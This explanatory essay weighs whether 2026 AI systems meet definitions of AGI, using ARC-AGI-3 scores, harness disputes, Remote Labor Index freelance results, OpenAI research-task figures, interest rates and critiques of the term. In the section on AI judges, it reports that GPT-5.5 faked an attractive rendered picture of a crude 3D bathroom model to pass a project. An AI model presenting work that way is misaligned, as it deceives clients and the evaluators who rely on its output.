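To find out how people do, ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco (486 people according to the technical paper, 458 according to a later account). Each person tried about nine games, once each, in a 90-minute session. About ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

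ARC Prize describes the result as humans solving 100% of the games. At least one person did solve each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, published in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, made a similar complaint about the previous test, that the leaderboard gave humans 100% when ARC Prize's own technical paper implied about 53%.

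### The scoring formula

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting moves. For each level that an AI system completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *a* is the number of moves the AI made and *h* is the human baseline. Thinking between moves doesn't count. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. An AI that never finishes the level gets zero. The score for a game is an average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The final score is the average over all the games.

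(The equation in the technical paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. But the paper's prose and the official documentation both give 115% as the maximum.)

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and a level score couldn't exceed 1. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median result among people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number was even, and raised the maximum level score to 1.15. ARC Prize explained that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out a good score however well someone played afterwards. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get 100%.

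Suppose a game has five levels, and five people finish each level in 12, 16, 20, 30 and 45 moves. The second-best player takes 16 moves and the median player takes 20. An AI finishes the first four levels and gets stuck on the last.

| Level | Weight | AI's moves | Score against second-best (16) | Score against median (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.15 (limited from 1.56) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
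| 3 | 3 | 25 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| **Game** | **15** | | **27.7%** | **40.5%** |

Measured against the median, the imaginary AI scores (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 40.5%. The change of baseline makes a big difference to its score, but ARC Prize reported a rise of only half a percentage point for the models of the time, because they finished almost no levels and an unfinished level scores zero against any baseline.

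### Did the formula keep machines down?

The best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the technical paper's revised table, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. Critics thought the scoring guaranteed such low results because it squared the penalty for extra moves, gave the most weight to the hardest levels and compared machines with an unusually good human.

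The models scored badly mainly because they didn't finish levels. The square can't explain much of the gap. ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. Without the square, it would earn at least 20%. Removing the square could therefore have multiplied a score by five at most, which would have raised Opus 4.6 from 0.5% to no more than 2.5%. Even full credit for every completed level would have raised it to no more than 12.5%.

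The critics have a better case about the human side of the comparison. "Humans 100%, AI below 1%" compares what a group of people can do between them with what a single system can do. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. That is still about a hundred times what any model scored in March.

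### From half a percent to 100%

Progress was slow for a few months, then very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of the later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't give the harness for each one. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 needed the "provider adapter", a harness that preserves a model's reasoning between moves.

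| 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.37% (original scoring) | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not given |
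| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not given |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Provider adapter |

Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.8% on the games, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.8% on the games. So a model can get good at the grid puzzles without getting good at learning a game. The difference could partly reflect years of training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2.

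With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. That median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful testers. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win. Instead, the best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

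ARC Prize hasn't published a comparison between Astra and the second-best human on each level. Using half the median number of moves would often beat that player too. In the example above, half the median is ten moves, fewer than the fastest of the five people needed. But the original baseline would probably have lowered Astra's 96% somewhat.

While playing, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called this development "extraordinarily vindicating" and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

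Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that he expected success only from "a completely new paradigm", probably without the transformer design that language models use. OpenAI has disclosed too little about Astra for outsiders to judge how far it departs from earlier models. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an openly available language model. The entry ran on a single graphics processor for nine hours without internet access and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It tests each guess about the rules with a few moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The result is strong evidence against Donkers's forecast but weaker evidence of general intelligence, because Frieder built the system for this contest.

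### One model, two scores

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct, because the same model played the same hidden games in two different harnesses.

The argument about harnesses began before Astra. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its recent moves and brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

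Chollet mostly accepted the criticism. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

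Good evidence already supported drawing the line there. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness, but scored 0% on another game with or without it. The researchers had supplied some of the intelligence, and their strategy didn't carry over to the other game. Kamradt had also said in the spring that he would accept whatever a company builds into its general commercial service, so allowing OpenAI's settings wasn't an exception for Astra.

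ARC Prize now reports results from both a standard harness and a provider adapter. In the standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and has to select which notes to carry forward. This makes it possible to compare different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The provider adapter applies the two settings that OpenAI had changed, which OpenAI's own products also use, so its results show the performance a customer would get.

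The adapter makes for a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If they had forgotten everything except their notes before each move, they would surely have needed more moves too. The standard harness is still a reasonable test of how well a model copes with that memory loss.

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin (2026) emphasises this comparison in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but that title goes too far. Sol had very similar help in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. The harness helps a model use what it has already worked out, so the score still depends on how much the model can work out.

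Constantin is right about another comparison. Many outlets, including her own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge jump for two months.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results separately because the human testers had no such tools.

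### Efficient in moves, expensive in dollars

Whether a system learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource we count. The technical paper mentions data, time, computing and risk, but uses the number of moves to stand for all of them, which it calls an "opinionated decision". A system that thinks for an hour before each move can therefore be rated more efficient than a person who plays the whole game in eight minutes, if it makes fewer moves.

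Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 a session, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed. People completed 42% of their attempts on the public games. At that rate, a completed game would cost about $35, including the bonus, making Astra roughly ten times as expensive as a person. The hidden games are harder for people, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower.

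Most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, so ARC Prize also makes a more extreme comparison that counts only the electricity that would power a human brain. At 20 watts, that electricity costs 0.067 cents per game, which makes Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. But this compares the cost of energy alone with a retail price that also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

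The test also doesn't account for anything a model learned before it saw the game. A move count doesn't measure how much text Astra needed to become a quick learner, which is the main issue for critics who object to language models' wasteful training. People also arrive with experience, including whatever evolution has built into them. ARC Prize tries to make the games so unfamiliar that earlier learning helps as little as possible. Whether that worked for Astra depends partly on whether OpenAI trained it on similar games. Kamradt says ARC Prize always asks companies about this, but ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't give OpenAI's answer.

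### What the definition still requires

ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI. It had said the same about any perfect score before a model came close to one, so this isn't moving the goalposts in the strict sense. Donkers said in the spring that solving the games wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't while the games remained unsolved. Kamradt called this a "falsifiable claim", and when ARC Prize published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

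By September, Astra's score had removed the best evidence that frontier models don't meet Chollet's definition, though it doesn't show that Astra does. Anyone who still uses that definition to argue that these models aren't AGI needs to name something else that people learn more efficiently.

The definition covers *any* skill, but ARC-AGI-3 tests very few. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and mechanics that always respond in the same way, unlike the real world. A successful human attempt typically took about eight minutes, so the games also can't show whether a system learns a job over several weeks as well as a new employee does.

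Chollet offered a more general test in December 2024, saying people would know that AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This test doesn't rely on any one benchmark, but it is hard to confirm, because such a task may exist even if designers can't think of it. How long each benchmark lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. Models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months, and Astra needed about six months from the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

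ARC Prize is considering recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) and open-ended innovation for its next tests. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already calls ARC-AGI-4 a test of innovation. These abilities are important, but most people have never invented anything significant. Unless the designers find a kind of innovation that ordinary people manage easily, a model could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still learn everything a typical human can.

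## Doing most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is roughly how employers judge people, since they care less about how quickly someone learned a job than about how good the work is. The definition avoids arguments about the nature of minds and focuses on what AI could do to the economy. But it is hard to apply, because nobody has a complete list of economically valuable work, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as autonomous, as outperforming, and as "most".

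### Autonomy, outperformance and "most"

The simplest measure of autonomy is the share of tasks a system finishes without anyone stepping in. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 transferred some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify for him, but only after he had spent three hours watching over it. That task would count as finished but not as unaided. A person usually chooses even an unaided task and checks the result, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much of that is allowed. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". They probably meant the same thing, although a system can be automated without being highly autonomous, as payroll software is.

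Outperformance could mean better quality, greater speed or a lower price. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional but costs a hundredth as much will take a lot of the market. Todd combines these factors by asking whom an employer would rather hire. He reads the definition as requiring that you would prefer the AI for almost any job, and he thinks current AI clearly doesn't meet that requirement. His test is sensible, but "almost any" is much stricter than the definition's "most".

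"Most" also depends on the unit. Suppose every job consists of ten equally valuable tasks, and AI is better than people at six of them. AI then outperforms people at 60% of work if we count tasks, but at none if we count whole jobs. Counting by money causes a different problem, because work that machines do cheaply stops being worth much. If AI took over half the economy's work, that half might shrink to a tenth of spending as people moved into work AI couldn't do. Fixing the list of jobs and wages at some date, say 2018, would solve this problem.

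The charter has no exception for physical work, so on a plain reading nursing, plumbing and farming all count. If people can do no more than half of economically valuable work from a computer, then no system without a body can meet the definition. Todd lists remote work and all work (including robotics) as separate milestones. That seems the best way to handle the ambiguity, since a system could reach the first many years before the second.

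### Real freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built the most direct test of the remote version. They collected 240 projects, mostly by paying experienced freelancers on Upwork for samples of work they had already done. Each project has a written brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished product. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

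An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The first agents often made crude mistakes, such as handing in empty files, eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drawings of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

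| Reported | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and most of the earlier ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, had improved the harness by mid-2026. The new version gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget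 ran out. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is therefore due to the better harness and bigger budgets. The budget for Fable 5 was up to $150 a project, not much less than the $200 the median professional charged. On small projects the AI may not have been cheaper.

Fable 5.2 looks closer to human level than its score of 41.3% suggests, because an equally skilled professional who redid every project would also score less than 100%. The freelancers chose which samples to sell and the researchers filtered them, so the comparison is with fairly good work, and judges would sometimes prefer the original to the second professional's version. Nobody has run that experiment, so how far below 100% the second professional would score is unknown.

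Other features of the scoring inflate the AI systems' results. Ties count as passes, although OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform humans. Judges in the original study spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, and a client who used the product for a month might find faults they missed. The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 design project. Manus passed on 2.5% of projects in 2025, but these were worth only $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Weighting by dollars is closer to OpenAI's definition, which refers to "economically valuable" work.

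Replacing the human judges with AI would make the grading less reliable. When the Center for AI Safety tried it, the automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file, and AI judges are bad at operating that kind of software for the same reason AI workers are.

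### Expert level on one test, 2.5% on another

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so neither result would have been a good basis for predicting the other.

Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Language models are good at these. Their own index includes far more design, video and 3D work, and it requires a finished product. Each benchmark fairly represents some kinds of work, and which one matters for OpenAI's definition depends on what most work consists of. If most of it were tasks like writing memos, AI would have been close to meeting the definition by the start of the year.

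Workplace scores for Astra are equally hard to convert into a share of the economy. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Like OpenAI's other results, these come without a human baseline. To show that Astra outperforms humans at most work, they would also have to come from a sample of tasks that represents what people get paid for. (The resemblance between Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the freelance projects is a coincidence. Astra's own result on those projects is about half as high.)

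### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Freelance projects arrive with a complete brief, whereas instructions for work inside an organisation are vaguer and a colleague can step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for this second kind of work. It estimates that the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

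These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, presumably ones they expected an agent to manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length would probably be lower. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, which could matter a lot. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and the success rates never changed, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the total would raise the average from 30% to 47%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the real increase came from a change in the mix. Some of it surely reflects better models, given how fast they improved on the freelance projects over the same months.

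The case is weakest on autonomy. In the company's previous report, from September, more than half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, and the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as The Rundown AI noted. The Rundown AI also reports that, by a looser measure Anthropic uses, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. A good junior employee works that way too, so this is a real achievement, but it is hard to call highly autonomous.

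OpenAI's researchers still find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The agents could be worth that much without being able to replace any one team member. Researchers also complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind Astra, though they said AI had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

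### Is slow adoption evidence of weak AI?

Some people look at the economy instead of benchmarks. They argue that if AI could do most paid work, employers would be using it for most paid work, and they aren't. Defenders of current systems reply that organisations take years to change. OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it a "capability overhang", and points out that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power" as a typical user. Anthropic has found that language models could in theory do 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, but that people use Claude for a smaller share of them.

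The defenders are right that low adoption is weak evidence about ability. A hospital may need a licensed human to sign a form, however good the AI is, and a company may take two years to approve new software. But the overhang can't explain everything, because ability is still a limit where institutions matter least. The Remote Labor Index involves no procurement department, regulator or sceptical manager, yet Astra fell short of the professional on about four projects in five. OpenAI's research teams are about as eager and well equipped as any users, and their agents failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received.

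The 94% figure also covers tasks that AI could perform in theory but may not perform reliably. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic adjusts for this by weighting each task by how often Claude succeeds and how important the task is to the job. If Claude could attempt 90% of a job's work and succeeded half the time, its share would fall to 45%. Even after this adjustment, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

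### From projects to a whole job

A high score, by contrast, can overstate how much paid work an AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, work that requires a team, such as project management, and jobs whose results take time to appear. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work the index omits. Freelance work may also be unusually easy to automate, because someone has already divided it into tasks that a stranger can do from written instructions, whereas much of an office worker's value lies in knowing which tasks need doing.

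In early 2026, a writer at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to get agents to do three parts of his job. They did worst on the dullest, a chore that takes him about two hours and includes copying a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Newer models might manage the copying, but he gave only a 10% chance that AI would do the whole chore unaided by the end of 2026.

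His more lasting point is that automating one task doesn't automate the whole job. Epoch's staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If AI learned to write better questions, the hard part would become understanding them well enough to ask good follow-ups in a live conversation. People who say "this job is just doing Y" and then forecast when AI will do Y will tend to expect automation too soon, because they don't notice the rest of the job until Y has been automated.

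Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. Agents finished some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes but still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. So we can't measure AI's progress across all paid work by the length of the jobs it can do. Someone who wants to know whether AI outperforms people at most work has to sample the work broadly.

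Still, current systems seem to have skills that carry over between jobs. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left workers free to move to others. They think an AI that could do all current remote work, without special training for each job, could probably also do new jobs as they appeared. If they are right, shifting bottlenecks only delay the point at which AI meets the criterion.

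### What interest rates can tell us

Halperin has a way of asking investors what they expect without relying on anyone's definition of AGI. He looks at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, which can be read from the yields on inflation-protected US government bonds. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the simplest textbook model,

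r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect, and θ is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. If θ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the real rate, which is Halperin's rule of thumb. With ρ at 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would push the real rate from 3% to 11%.

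Nothing like that has happened. Real interest rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to AI companies' spending on data centres, but Astra's release raised them very little. He cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, which found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases and stayed down for weeks. He takes this as a sign of disappointment. In a survey he helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a point to annual growth.

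Halperin has good reasons to prefer interest rates to share prices. On the first trading day after Huang's announcement, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, a data-centre company with close ties to OpenAI, rose 15%. The two leading AI labs had no publicly traded shares at the time. Fierce competition might keep AI profits low, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future earnings, so a genuine AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall.

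Interest rates are a cleaner signal, but still a noisy one. By the rule of thumb, a rise of three or four points would mean that investors expect that much extra growth, which Halperin doesn't believe. Too much else moves interest rates. An effect of half a point could easily get lost in a rise of that size, so the method is better at ruling out expectations of explosive growth than at detecting expectations of a modest boom. A fall in yields after a release is also ambiguous, because, as Halperin mentions, fear of AI might drive investors into Treasuries and lower yields even if the new model had impressed everyone.

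A more basic problem is that this argument is about growth, while OpenAI's definition is about ability. An investor could believe that AI already does most paid work better than people, but that laws and habits will spread the effects over thirty years. Another might expect explosive growth from a system that is very good at scientific research but bad at most jobs. Low rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They are much weaker evidence about whether Astra can do an accountant's job.

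### A result that would count

A fair test of the charter's definition would draw jobs from a list of occupations and wages in a fixed year, in proportion to each occupation's total pay. The AI would hold each job for a few months, with the access and training that a new employee gets. A manager could assign work and give feedback, but nobody could quietly fix the output. Employers would then compare the AI's results with those of an ordinary professional, without knowing which were which. The AI would meet the definition if its results were better, at no greater cost, in jobs that account for more than half of all pay. Hiding the worker's identity would be difficult in many jobs, and the test would be very expensive, but governments and large companies have paid for bigger experiments.

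A system could pass a remote-only version much sooner, and people who announce AGI on that basis should say that they have left out physical work. Astra doesn't meet even that version on current evidence. It scores 21% on the Remote Labor Index, far short of most projects, and the index omits some of the hardest parts of remote employment. Fable 5.2 is close enough that its successor might well pass half of the projects. That would be a strong reason to start testing whole jobs, because the freelance index would then be of little further use in judging whether a system can do "most" remote work.

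## The case that the label serves its users and should be dropped

Even if a system passed that test on whole jobs, people who require human-like memory or quick learning could still refuse to call it AGI. Some critics conclude that the term itself is the problem. They argue that no evidence about abilities can settle what "AGI" means, and that companies benefit from the confusion because they can announce AGI, or put it off, when it suits them.

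### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie pointed out that some disputes about words go on indefinitely, even among well-informed, clear-headed people. He called terms such as "art" and "democracy" essentially contested concepts. To explain the idea, he imagined a sport in which each team has its own style and the title of champion goes to whichever team plays best, regardless of points. Each team's supporters argue that their style is what playing well means. More match statistics wouldn't settle the argument, and neither would separate titles for the fastest and strongest teams, because they all want the title of champion.

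Gallie set several conditions for a concept of this kind. The term must express approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can weigh differently, and new cases must be able to change how people use it. Rival users must also know that others dispute their use of the term, and must trace it back to an example they all accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that AGI meets several of these conditions but leaves open whether it has a shared example. (Human intelligence is an obvious candidate.) The paper predicts that evidence about abilities won't end the dispute by itself.

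Much of the argument about AGI is simpler than Gallie's cases, because people are just applying different criteria. But Gallie's idea helps explain why they would probably keep arguing even if everyone stated their criteria. People treat "AGI" as a title, and few would be satisfied with "AGI in sense one" for today's models and "AGI in sense two" for something later.

Evidence can't tell us which criterion to use, but it can sometimes settle the matter by making the choice less important. If a system met all five of the main criteria, there would be little left to dispute, just as nobody argues over whether a pocket calculator is generally intelligent, since it meets none of them.

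### "Human level" at what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues on more technical grounds that the term is undefined as people normally use it. The most common short definition is "human-level intelligence", but people differ widely, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine abilities, and no fixed budget of time and tools. Majumdar adds that humans aren't general in any formal sense, since they are adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks and fail at large sums that are trivial for a computer. The paper calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison" that can't serve as a definition.

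Majumdar's alternative treats generality as a relation between a system and a set of tasks. Anyone who claims that a system *A* is AGI has to specify the tasks, how often each kind comes up (a distribution, μ), how to score performance (Π), and the resources allowed (*B*). One measure of generality is then the expected score on a task τ drawn from that distribution:

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Suppose a person scores 70 out of 100 on both desk work and physical work, while an AI system scores 95 on desk work and 20 on physical work. If desk work makes up 80% of the tasks, the system averages 80 and beats the person. If it makes up half, the system averages 57.5 and loses. Their averages are equal when desk work makes up two thirds.

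Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the score a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. If that share is 10%, the system scores only 20 even when 80% of the tasks are desk work, because the other 20% are physical. The verdict on the same system therefore changes again.

The paper also proves that a system can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks. How much this matters depends on what counts as a small change. If testers replace 1% of the tasks, an average score out of 100 can move by at most one point, so only a system within a point of the threshold could lose the status. But if they slightly reword every task, a model that handles one wording and not another could lose many more points.

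Majumdar also shows that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The same is true of nearly every interesting question about what a program does, yet engineers still test software. The result rules out an infallible test for AGI, but tests can still provide good evidence about whether a particular system qualifies.

The paper gives a strong reason to ask for the missing details and a weaker one to drop the term "human level". "Fluent in French" also leaves out whose French and in what situations, but language examiners fill in those details.

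### A procedure for judging claims

Aguilera Briones doesn't propose yet another definition of AGI. The paper offers a way to judge whether an existing one is fit for public use, starting with five questions:

1. Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
2. Does the definition require breadth, across areas fixed in advance or on tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
3. Does it specify whether the system has to set its own goals?
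4. Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which humans?
5. Does the rule keep its meaning over time, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results?

Each answer earns a rating of high, partial or low, and there is no total score.

| Definition | 1. Testable | 2. Broad | 3. Clear on autonomy | 4. Clear comparison | 5. Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
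| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-ability profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate audit then covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule.

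Aguilera Briones takes as an example the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only the first definition in the table could support this claim. It sounds more demanding than it is because the ten-ability definition also uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, but requires a match across the whole profile of abilities, including memory.

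The evidence in this demonstration dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so anyone repeating the exercise would have to recheck the verdict under Chollet's definition. New evidence can overturn the verdict under a given definition quite quickly, even if it can't establish which definition should count.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. The audit is probably the more useful half, because it records facts that comparisons of definitions usually leave out.

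It would be especially useful to governments that regulate AI with definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones calls them "definition-takers" and gives Latin America as an example. The nineteen countries in a regional AI index produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. They have little influence over the definitions that the leading laboratories and standards bodies set. Aguilera Briones wants countries to be able to check and contest the definitions they adopt, rather than each invent its own.

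### Proposals to drop the term

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no threshold of ability will bring a sudden change in AI's effects on the world, because businesses need years to build products around a new ability and to change how they work. Anyone could recognise the first nuclear test as a milestone. But if a company announces AGI, under whatever definition, Kapoor and Narayanan think businesses and policymakers have no reason to act differently the next day.

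Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI mainly as a goal. In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they argue that the term makes researchers seem to agree on what they are working towards when they don't. They say it also hides value judgments about which abilities matter and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. They would prefer researchers to pursue a variety of more specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

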